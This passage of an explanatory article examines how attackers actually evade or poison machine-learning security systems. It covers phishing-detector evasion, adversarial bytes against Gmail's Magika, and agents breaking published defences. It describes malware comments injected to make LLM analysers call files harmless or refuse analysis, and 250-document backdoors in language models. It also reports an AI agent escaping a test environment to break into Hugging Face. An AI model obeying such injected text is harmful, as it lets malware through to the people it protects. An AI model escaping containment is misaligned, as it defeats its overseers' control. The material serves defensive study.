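In the third case, people did set out to fool the detectors, and the organisers kept records. Contestants in the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors estimated the probability that each page was phishing. A page earned a point for each detector whose estimate fell below 10%, so a perfect score was 70. The contest ran for 42 days with a public leaderboard, and ties went to the contestant who had used fewer queries.

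Four teams scored 70:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Many research papers compare attacks by the number of queries they use, which leaves out human labor. The winning attack used the fewest, 97% fewer than the fourth-placed attack. But two scientists from the security company Kaspersky produced it using detailed knowledge of how web pages work, while the fourth-placed team seems to have automated most of the job. If a query costs one cent and an hour of expert work costs $50, the fourth team's 9,662 extra queries cost about $97, or about two hours of expert work. At those prices, the winning attack was more expensive if the winners spent over two hours more than the fourth team did.

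How hard a detector is to query also depends on the defender. The contest didn't limit submissions, but an attacker who made thousands of rapid attempts on Facebook would probably lose the account. The commercial phishing detector doesn't give outsiders a score, so to test a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, put the page online and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

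Elapsed time is also an unreliable measure of effort. The third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12, while the winning pair finished on day 42, the last day. Apruzzese and colleagues describe this as an eightfold difference in time, although two people working for 42 days is seven times one person working for 12. Both figures depend on the pair having worked throughout, but they reported that they had chosen to wait and see how others did. The organisers logged submissions but not individual queries or hours of work, so nobody outside the team knows how long the attack took.

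The leaderboard also influenced the methods. From day 12, everyone knew that a perfect score was possible and that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The winners said they had first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw that the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account. The score of 343 appeared on day 41, and seven hours later the winners submitted nine pages that beat every detector. Whether or not the account is true, the winners limited their queries because the rules rewarded it, whereas a phisher who wants passwords would have stopped at the first version of a page that worked.

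### What the research papers measured

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, selected from the 1,549 presented at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the selected papers, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images, while about 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Four fifths attacked only models that the researchers had built themselves, and none tested an invisible system like Facebook's.

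Fewer than 30% of the 2019 papers measured the cost of an attack or defence in any way, compared with more than 60% in both 2020 and 2021. Across all three years, 27% of the papers didn't mention cost at all. The measurements usually covered queries, equipment or lost accuracy, and left out people's time and expertise.

The terminology was also inconsistent. An attacker who knew everything about the model except its training data was "grey-box" in one paper and "white-box" in another. The review leaves out machine-learning conferences, where many papers on adversarial examples appear, so its percentages describe only security research.

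Apruzzese and colleagues make four recommendations. Threat models should state what the attacker knows about every part of the system and what the attacker can do to it. They should also include costs for both attacker and defender. Companies and academics should work together, for example by publishing outlines of real systems or by rewarding researchers who report flaws. Researchers should release their code, as they did for 51% of the papers, and learn from errors in each other's code rather than assign blame for them.

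To apply the second recommendation, a defender first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with the resources it would take. The defender then combines that likelihood with the potential damage to assess the risk, and decides whether a countermeasure is justified. Researchers could estimate the labour behind an attack from its code history, which records when each part was written. They should also ask whether a simple rule would stop the attack soon after its first success, because if so, a criminal would have little reason to develop it.

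The attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. If ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays the ransom, the company that sold the detector may lose nothing, and may even earn a fee for helping with the recovery. That company is best able to improve the detector, but it may therefore have less reason to do so than its customers would like.

### Whether people notice

A phishing page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person, who might recognize it as phishing from the tricks in the table. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 volunteers screenshots of 18 real phishing pages that had evaded part of a commercial detector, along with two legitimate pages. To avoid suspicion, they advertised the study as a survey about website content. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that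 each screenshot showed a popular brand's page.

The phishing pages received an average rating of about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who described themselves as heavily involved with IT were slightly more sceptical overall, giving an average of 3.98, compared with 4.27 for more casual users. On the first four pages, however, the two groups did not differ significantly. The IT group's advantage appeared later, perhaps because its members had become suspicious by then, or because the researchers had put the most obvious fakes at the end.

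These ratings do not measure how many people would have entered a password. Participants could agree that a page belonged to a brand without trusting it, and they saw screenshots without the email or message that would normally lead someone to the page. The researchers also chose pages of varying difficulty instead of drawing them at random. Most of the evasive pages the company supplied were poorly made, so the average one may be less convincing than those in the study.

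In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared evasive pages with ordinary phishing, which the earlier design had not done. They recruited 470 people in the United States, told them the study was about phishing and asked them to judge 15 screenshots each. Every participant saw seven legitimate pages, along with either eight ordinary phishing pages or eight evasive ones, with half of the participants in each group. Four of the evasive pages came from the laboratory and four from real phishers, taken from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had analysed.

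For the laboratory pages, Yuan and colleagues trained a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They altered phishing pages in four ways and kept the versions that evaded the detector.

| Type of page | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Evasive, with added typing errors | 85% |
| Evasive, with one of three other changes | 50–56% |
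| Evasive, made by real phishers | 63% |
| Legitimate | 86–88% |

The three other changes were a row of small images at the bottom, a password field that displayed what the user typed, and a new background. None made a page significantly easier to recognise than an ordinary phishing page. Even people who correctly identified such a page rarely mentioned the change. Only 3 of the 89 comments analysed on pages with a new background referred to it. A change that alters a great many pixels can therefore attract less notice than a missing letter.

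Typing errors multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 5.6. That may seem to make them useless to a phisher, but it depends on how many potential victims have the detector. Ordinary pages get past it 2% of the time and fool 49% of the people who see them, so they would fool about 1% of people who use it. Misspelled pages that always get past would fool 15%. Among people without the detector, the ordinary pages do better, by 49% to 15%. If q is the share of potential victims who use the detector, the two kinds of page do equally well when

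0.49(1 − q) + 0.01q = 0.15

which gives q = 0.71. A phisher who had to choose one version for everybody would gain from the typing errors only if more than about 71% of the targets used this detector. Changing the background is a better choice, since it fools both the detector and about half of the viewers.

The odds of recognising the real phishers' pages as phishing were about 1.6 times as high as for ordinary phishing pages, so evasion may have made them less convincing. The comparison is imperfect because these pages covered only eight brands and differed from the ordinary ones in many other ways. The percentages in the table are also a rough upper limit on how well people detect phishing, because participants were warned about fakes and users who don't expect them are likely to miss more.

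In both studies, people did slightly worse with familiar brands. Draganovic and colleagues found higher average agreement among participants who knew the brand (4.14 against 3.96). Yuan and colleagues found that the odds of a correct judgement were about 16% lower for people who visited the brand's site at least sometimes, and suspected overconfidence was the cause. A security company could use such results to prioritise the pages that both its detector and people miss.

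### Attackers who have not appeared yet

Researchers who study worst cases can reply that past attackers are a poor guide to future ones. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a capable adversary might attack the models, and they consider it appropriate for researchers to test against attackers with perfect knowledge. They disagree with much of the field about what companies should fix first.

Staff at the security company Sophos made the same point in a public exchange in July 2022. Joshua Saxe, its chief AI scientist, wrote that adversarial examples were not his team's first priority. Konstantin Berlin, who led the team, argued that cybercrime is a business, and that computing the alteration costs much less than building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable common feature. He bet that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if someone used them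 on a large scale. Battista Biggio, one of the first researchers to compute such attacks, answered that the research raises the attacker's costs and shows that models don't learn what their makers expect.

Apruzzese and colleagues point out that both arguments can be right, because Berlin was thinking of mass attacks and much of the research concerns subtle ones. A company that sees the same trick a thousand times can write a rule against it, but has less chance to do so if someone uses the trick once, against a valuable target.

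Computed attacks can also be the easier option. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) agree that real adversaries have very rarely used gradients, but they found a case where using them would have made sense. Gmail used a model to decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment, and Google had published that model. An attacker could therefore use their own machine to compute a small change to a malicious file that would send it to the wrong scanner, and would not need to fool the right one. Google has since deployed a defence.

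Attackers who cannot get the model may build a substitute, compute an attack on it and hope it also works on the original. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) reports about 13,000 tests of this approach on simple image tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. The attacks were less effective when the substitute had a different design or different training data, or when its data contained the two categories in different proportions. An outsider usually does not know any of these details. Simple ways of obscuring an image, which need no substitute, often worked well.

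How much a company should worry about computed attacks therefore depends partly on whether outsiders can obtain its model and on what happens if they do. One of the reviewers of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* distinguished defences that hold when the attacker can only send queries from defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Facebook's system has elements of both. Limits on automated posting would still hinder a spammer who knew about them, but a former employee who knew what usually triggers each layer would find a deleted post much less confusing.

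### Phishing since 2022

Phishing sites have gained more technical defences in recent years, but most of the documented ones keep scanners away from the page instead of fooling the model that would classify it. In this practice, called cloaking, the site checks details such as a visitor's browser or internet address, then shows the fake login page to likely victims and something harmless, or nothing, to a security company's scanner. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an earlier study that found cloaking code in 2,831 of 2,933 phishing kits. These kits are ready-made packages of files for setting up a fake site, so buyers do not need to know how the cloaking works.

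Much of this code is crude. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) describes a kit imitating Bank of America that checks each visitor against a fixed list of banned addresses. Another kit blocks anyone whose internet provider has "University" in its name, presumably to avoid researchers. In 314 of 732 live kits, the code contained access keys for bots on the messaging service Telegram, which anyone who obtained the kit could find.

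Other phishers plan more carefully. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, a study from the French research institute EURECOM, found that most of the attacks it observed were small but well prepared. Many of the attackers had registered their web addresses weeks in advance, because security products treat new ones as suspicious. They used commercial bot-detection services, which legitimate websites also use against spammers. Some put the link in a QR code so that employees would open it on their personal phones, outside the company's defences. These methods require patience and some technical skill, but no knowledge of the detector's parameters.

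Even when a detector can load the page, phishers can evade it by leaving out the logo. *TraceScope* (2026) describes generic "security update" pages that ask for an email address and password without naming any company. Detectors that look for logos caught at most about 12% of these pages, while the paper's own system, which also examines the page's code and behaviour, caught 56%. Some phishers also hosted their forms on Google Forms, since filters tend to trust Google's address. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) reports that many kits now evade detectors that read text by displaying the login form as an image or splitting its words into small pieces.

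Language models can produce the same effect by accident. *PhishGen* (2026) tested Phishpedia, a detector that recognises logos, on phishing pages written by several models. Phishpedia flagged only 15.5% of the working pages, largely because the models usually reproduced a brand's name but not its logo. GPT-4.1 included a recognisable logo on 84.6% of its pages imitating Facebook, and Phishpedia caught 87.5% of them. People who judged how closely the pages resembled the originals often mentioned missing or broken logos. A model that copied logos better would therefore make more convincing pages, but this kind of detector would be more likely to catch them.

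## Malware authors and the language models that read their code

Some people who write malware (software designed to steal data, take over computers or do other harm) add a message to the program, addressed to the language model that will inspect it. This takes even less skill than blurring the logo on a phishing page.

### How the message reaches the model

Security companies receive more suspicious files than their analysts can read, and they increasingly ask a language model for a first verdict. A program extracts the readable text from a file, including commands, web addresses and comments (notes that programmers leave for each other). It sends this text to the model and asks, for example, whether the file is malicious or what one of its functions does. The company may block or release the file based on the answer, or pass the answer to an analyst.

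A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so a malware author can write anything in them without changing what the malware does. But a language model receives the analyst's question and the contents of the file together, and may treat a sentence in the file as part of its instructions. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for an attacker placing text in material that a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction.

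The most systematic account is *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco. It traces the practice through 84 samples that the group collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples belong to four malware families, or groups of related programs. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer. Its author added two lines that assure AI systems the file is harmless and claim an innocent purpose that nothing in the code serves.

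Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts by at least four actors. None of these scripts was a variant of FRUITSHELL. One belonged to an advanced collection, so the copying was not limited to crude malware.

Talos also tested such messages, and the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The author cannot encrypt the message, because the model has to read it, so researchers can also read it and use it to find the file. Talos searches for sentences addressed to AI systems with a toolkit that Fetterman (2026) describes in *Introducing CAIRN*. The toolkit works from records about each file, such as text that other tools have already extracted, and never has to open or run the malware.

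Talos was looking for files with such messages, so we also can't use its 84 samples to estimate how common these files are among malware in general.

### Why use a trick that usually fails?

The message takes almost no effort to add, so it doesn't have to work often to be worthwhile. Suppose an author sends a file to 100 companies, and at 20 of them a language model decides whether to stop the file and would normally do so. If the message works 35% of the time, the file gets into seven of those companies. The message hurts the author only at companies that would have missed the file without it but catch it by searching for such text. If there are fewer than seven of these, the file gets into more companies with the message than without it.

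More generally, if m is the share of targets where a model would have stopped the file, s the message's success rate and r the share of targets that catch the file only because of the message, the trick pays when

m × s > r

With a success rate of 5%, the author in the example would gain one company, and including the message would be a mistake if two defenders searched for its text. Since searching is easy, the trick should stop being worthwhile once even a few defenders do it.

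The author probably won't notice when that happens. Participants in the spam experiment saw each verdict immediately, but a malware author rarely learns why a file failed or whether a language model examined it. The author can try the message on a public chatbot, but usually doesn't know which model the target's security company uses or what question the company asks it. Without this information, the author has little reason to drop the message and no good way to improve it. The word-for-word copying suggests that many authors don't try to improve it.

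Malware authors also commonly copy code. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), the malware analyst Lindsay Kaye describes programs that still contain example code from the internet, including its placeholder names. Some messages to AI systems have spread in a similar way. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos traced one to a red-team instructor, who teaches others to test defences by attacking them. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack.

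Some people add such a message without a victim in mind. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) analysed an early prototype that looked like an experiment or an isolated component. Its message failed against some models, and the researchers could only speculate about the author's aim. Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at Check Point, told The Stack that the program was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

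Groups with ties to governments have since adopted the trick anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* reports on a program that the security company SentinelOne attributes to North Korean activity with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages about memory errors, repeated failures and other technical problems, apparently to make an AI agent stop analyzing it. Earlier samples used a single block of text.

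*GuardBreaker*, from the security company ESET, describes an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The group added a comment asking for help with a forbidden subject, so that a language model would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET calls this a "very simple" attempt. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a similar message in spyware.

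As a further precaution, UAC-0099 had checked in recent attacks whether the target's computer was running well-known analysis tools. A group that already takes such steps loses little by adding the message, even if it expects it to fail most of the time. A group's skill is therefore a poor guide to how sophisticated any one of its tricks is.

### Refusals, long files and human checks

Attackers can benefit from provoking a refusal because refusals already cause trouble for defenders. The SC Media commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted AI to help reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The first models it tried, which ran on their makers' servers, blocked the work because their safety rules could not distinguish an investigator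 submitting attack code from an attacker. The company then used a model on its own computers. The attack log alone had triggered the refusals; nobody had planted a message to cause them.

A refusal helps a malware author only if the security system treats an unfinished analysis as a pass. ESET therefore recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks, and that no single model be allowed to declare a file safe. Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's work on AI, adds in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. Fetterman wants companies to keep the models but build their systems to treat text inside a sample only as evidence. This is hard because today's language models cannot reliably separate instructions from other text.

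Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) examines in more detail how well the messages work. Cloudflare, which runs other companies' code on its network, found some in customers' scripts in March 2026. Its researchers then added similar messages to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, and submitted the scripts to seven language models in a total of 18,400 calls.

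Comments written to persuade the models varied widely in their effect. For one of the cheaper models, a modest number of comments cut the detection rate from 90% to 67%. With far more comments, some models flagged the repetition as suspicious, and detection recovered towards its original level. File size mattered more. The models caught only 12–18% of the malicious scripts in very large files, regardless of the comments' content, because harmless code filled the space the model could process or buried the few malicious lines.

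Detection was also low, at 53%, when the comments made up a tiny share of the file. Cloudflare attributes this to a few messages being able to influence a model without arousing suspicion. But these files also tend to be long, which may account for part of the drop. If so, a malware author may credit the message when the rest of the file prevented detection.

### What it took to get past Gmail

Computing a change that fools a classifier takes much rarer skills than writing a comment. Nasr and colleagues computed such a change to fool Magika, the model that decides which scanner should examine a Gmail attachment. All ten worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and one of them, Yanick Fratantonio, was a developer of Magika. They had permission from the Gmail team and sent malicious files only to their own accounts.

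Some of their advantages were also available to outsiders. The researchers sent Gmail several files and confirmed that its copy of Magika behaved like the one Google had published, so they could work from the published copy. They also adapted an existing method for attacking language models.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however long the file is. When the researchers ignored whether an altered file would still work, changing five bytes was enough to fool the model 90% of the time. Malware has to work, so they then changed only bytes that a program ignores when it opens the file. Finding these bytes took detailed knowledge of each file format. On seven common formats, changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, was enough for a 90% success rate.

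To show that malware could get through Gmail, the researchers had to start with a malicious document that popular antivirus programs missed and get around several simpler checks, besides fooling Magika. They succeeded, but the document might not have opened on every recipient's computer.

The number of bytes a malware author can change has no natural limit, unlike the budget ε for a photograph, because nobody looks at the bytes. An author can change 1,000 of them if necessary, as long as the program still runs. Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes to compare defences, but acknowledge that the count does not fully capture an attacker's effort.

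They then looked for a version of Magika that Gmail could use while the original stayed public. An attacker would then have to compute the attack on substitute models.

| Gmail's private version | Result |
|---|---|
| Same as the public one | About 90% of attacks succeed with 10 changed bytes |
| Retrained from a different random start | 35% succeed with 10 bytes and one substitute, more with several |
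| Also trained on attacked files | Accuracy on ordinary files falls from 99% to 97%, or below 90% with stronger training |
| Reads bytes scrambled with a secret key | 20% succeed with 50 bytes, even for an attacker with many substitutes |

Google deployed the last version. Before the file reaches Magika, one round of a standard encryption method scrambles the bytes, so an attacker without the key can't predict how changing the file will alter the model's input. More rounds would also hide the patterns Magika needs to recognise file types. A single round adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker could still succeed by obtaining the key and the model, or by changing enough bytes, but the published model no longer helps attackers much.

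Nasr and colleagues note that writing malware and computing adversarial examples usually require different expertise. A criminal group would need both, and would have to find a target whose model it could copy or imitate. The malware authors who copied the FRUITSHELL comment did not have to compute adversarial examples or find such a target. The researchers kept their attack code private to prevent malware authors from using it, so a group would have to repeat much of their work.

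### How much of the skill AI can supply

A group without such an expert could ask an AI agent to do the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples, a task that specialists write research papers about.

The researchers started with more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 on suitable defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after several hours of work, but they got 51 defences from 46 papers working. They added 24 exercises from an online course, which were versions of known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

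For each defence, the agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a fixed budget so that the protected classifier made errors. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. In the version of the study published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models and a combination of several agents:

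| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 did only slightly better than 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises, but it broke more than twice as many real defences. Anyone who tested the models only on the exercises would have missed most of the progress.

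The earlier version of the study shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck. The agent had to complete four stages, which copied the way a human expert works:

| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the protected classifier in a standard form | 31 |
| Compute a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make one step in the gradient's direction work as an attack | 13 |
| Break the defence with repeated steps | 11 |

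Of the 40 failures, 20 happened at the first stage, before the agent began attacking. Old software caused much of the trouble. No model in that version broke any of the 16 defences that used an early release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that release. These are ordinary programming problems, so an agent that got better at handling old, untidy code could break more defences without learning anything new about adversarial examples.

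The agents still relied partly on human experts. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The scores in the earlier version come from an agent that Carlini and colleagues designed for this task, and dividing the work into the right four stages took expertise. A criminal could reuse such an agent once someone had published it, but would also need the target's code, which the benchmark supplied. All the defences protected image classifiers, so the scores are only indirect evidence about malware detectors.

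The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 an attempt and succeeded 13% of the time, so it broke one real defence for about every $4 spent, not counting the researchers' work on the agent. The same money would pay for about five minutes of an expert's time at $50 an hour.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did much worse without those methods to build on.

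### What criminals do with cheaper skill

These tests measure what AI agents can do and how much it costs. There is little evidence on whether criminals use agents to fool classifiers, which the tests do not measure.

Criminals do use AI in other ways. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers see both criminal and state-backed groups adopting systems of several AI agents to speed up break-ins. An agent that finds a way into a network has little need to alter bytes to evade a malware classifier, unless the classifier is blocking it.

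Between July 2025 and June 2026, the response team at the security company Sophos tagged 86 cases for possible AI involvement and confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. Sophos analysts found four more cases through their own investigations, including one in which the attacker had used Cursor, an AI programming tool, to help evade detection. Evading detection does not always mean fooling a machine-learning model, because many security products also rely on fixed rules.

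Records from attackers' own computers are more revealing. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), Talos analysed prompts that attackers had typed into AI programming tools. According to a Cisco Talos summary, the attackers used AI to write software and look for vulnerabilities, and novices produced buggy malware with it. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes the team's finding that most attackers tried to get the models to cooperate by simply claiming to have permission. These logs come from people who left them behind, so they may underrepresent careful attackers.

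Defenders can write a rule against a version of a program they have seen, but AI can also help an author produce more versions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found seven builds of one program from a six-day period and took the pace as a sign of AI assistance. The company's detection service recognised all seven as malware. Kaye sees the same growth in advertising fraud, where campaigns that once used tens of fake apps now use hundreds. However, the apps share technical features, which makes them easier to recognise as a group.

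The cheapest tricks remain useful even as skill becomes cheaper. Even at $4 for each success, a computed attack costs more than a copied comment and requires a model to practise on. It becomes attractive mainly when a classifier blocks something valuable and simpler methods have failed, or when the operator has published the model, as Google had.

Computed attacks would also be harder for researchers to find. A message to a language model is readable text that Talos can search for, whereas a few altered bytes in an unused part of a file look like any others. Researchers may therefore report many messages and few computed attacks partly because messages are easier to find. A company that replaces a vulnerable model could look for earlier attacks by running the old and new versions on files it later identified as malware, then examining the files that the two versions classify differently.

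## Poisoning by crowds, propagandists and insiders

Most of the attackers described so far tried to get past a finished model. Poisoning happens earlier, while the owner is still collecting data or training, so the attacker needs a way to get material into the training set. Technical papers usually assume the attacker has one and measure how much damage a given amount of material can do.

### One percent of a mailbox

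In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an attacker who sends the victim emails full of ordinary English words. The victim correctly marks these emails as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam when it is next retrained.

Like Naive Bayes, SpamBayes gives each word a score, but on a scale from 0 (honest) to 1 (spam). If a is the share of spam that contains the word and b is the share of honest mail that contains it, the score, before a correction for rare words, is

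a / (a + b)

Suppose "auditor" occurs in 1 of 5,000 spam emails and 9 of 5,000 honest ones, which gives it a score of 0.1. If the owner then trains the filter on 101 attack emails that contain "auditor", the word occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.92.

With a training set of 10,000 emails, 101 attack emails (about 1%) made the filter misclassify 36% of honest mail. But each attack email contained 90,000 different words. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they held 6.4 times as much text as the original mail. At 1%, they would therefore have supplied about three quarters of all the text, and anyone who looked through the training data would probably have noticed them. Nelson and colleagues did not consider that possibility.

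Nelson and colleagues also had to assume a motive. A spammer might want people to give up on the filter and switch it off, or a company bidding for a contract might want its rivals' bids to land in the spam folder. To block a rival's bid, the attacker sends emails full of words that the bid is likely to contain. With 300 such emails and a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the targeted messages changed how the filter classified 60% of them. The attack requires that an attacker can get emails into the training data, which Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption. The assumption is plausible because anyone can send an email, but they had no example of a company that had tried the attack.

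### Why 250 documents may be enough

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned text a backdoor requires. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers usually trained them on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models generally received more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger followed by random text, then compared what each model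 wrote with and without the trigger.

Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it. This happened even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two ways of counting give very different pictures:

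| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Documents needed to control 0.1% | about 7,000 | about 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |

Large models may be easier to poison than small ones, because their developers collect text from more places, which gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. If attackers instead needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, large models would be safer because they train on more of it.

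The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the percentage when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German. The same was true when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples, to make a chatbot answer harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic says the main result applies to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that chatbots normally get before release. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages.

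Souly and colleagues also placed the documents in the training set themselves. An outsider would have to publish pages that a developer collects and does not filter out. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a widely used training set, which is far more than 250 documents. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker could try to become one, but there is less research on how feasible that is.

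It is less clear who would want a chatbot that writes gibberish after a secret phrase. People who try to influence models in practice often want a more visible result. For example, some artists alter their own pictures to spoil image generators.

### The crowd that taunted Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a young American, on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist abuse, and the company took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised two days after the launch. He attributed the abuse to a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a vulnerability that he did not describe.

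The users needed only a Twitter account and a few minutes. Some seem to have just wanted to see how offensive they could make a large company's product, and each success gave them a screenshot to show to others. They also got immediate feedback, unlike a spammer on Facebook. Microsoft discovered the attack quickly because the abuse was public, as the users wanted. An attacker who plants a backdoor, by contrast, has to avoid attention until somebody uses the trigger.

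It is uncertain how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay, often cited as a case of poisoning, learned from its users. Users could tell it to repeat a sentence, and some of its worst posts were repetitions, which require no change to the model. Microsoft never published enough detail to distinguish these from posts that Tay composed from what users had taught it. The case is better evidence that a crowd will attack a chatbot for fun than of how much text it takes to retrain one.

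### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

People submit suspicious files to VirusTotal, which scans them with many antivirus programs and reports the verdicts. Security companies also use these files and verdicts to build their own detectors, so someone who uploads a file may influence a model at a company they have never dealt with.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in one family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment). According to a copy of an early version hosted by Hack Liberty, many samples had arrived within a short time. They contained the same readable text, shared 74% to 98% of their code, and had the same compile time, which is normally when the code was turned into a program. Someone had used a tool to create mutated versions of a single file. Some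 of these would not run but still received the family's label, which is also recorded in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

A detector trained on such files could learn to recognise the tool's meaningless changes instead of what makes ransomware dangerous. It might then miss real samples or block harmless programs with similar code. Neither account identifies a detector that this happened to.

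Nobody knows who uploaded the files or why. The person may have wanted to corrupt training data, but could also have been trying out the tool or checking which versions antivirus programs would miss. Anyone could upload files, and making each extra version with the tool took almost no effort. The researchers noticed the files because so many arrived at once, so the uploader seems to have done little to hide them. A poisoner who needed only 250 files could have spread the uploads over a year.

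### The Pravda network

Propagandists can publish far more than pranksters can. The Pravda network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper, is a group of websites that copy and translate pro-Russian material in bulk. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day.

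The copying takes little effort. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR traced 80% of the German edition's sources to Telegram channels. It names the founder as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer who had worked on search-engine rankings.

Few people seem to read the sites, so researchers suspected that they were meant for software. The American Sunlight Project recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the pages were so awkward for human visitors that they seemed to be meant mainly for automated copying. The group called the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model), but wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Sadeghi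 and Blachez treated the intent as confirmed. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that promoting Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that the idea existed, but does not establish what the network's operator intended.

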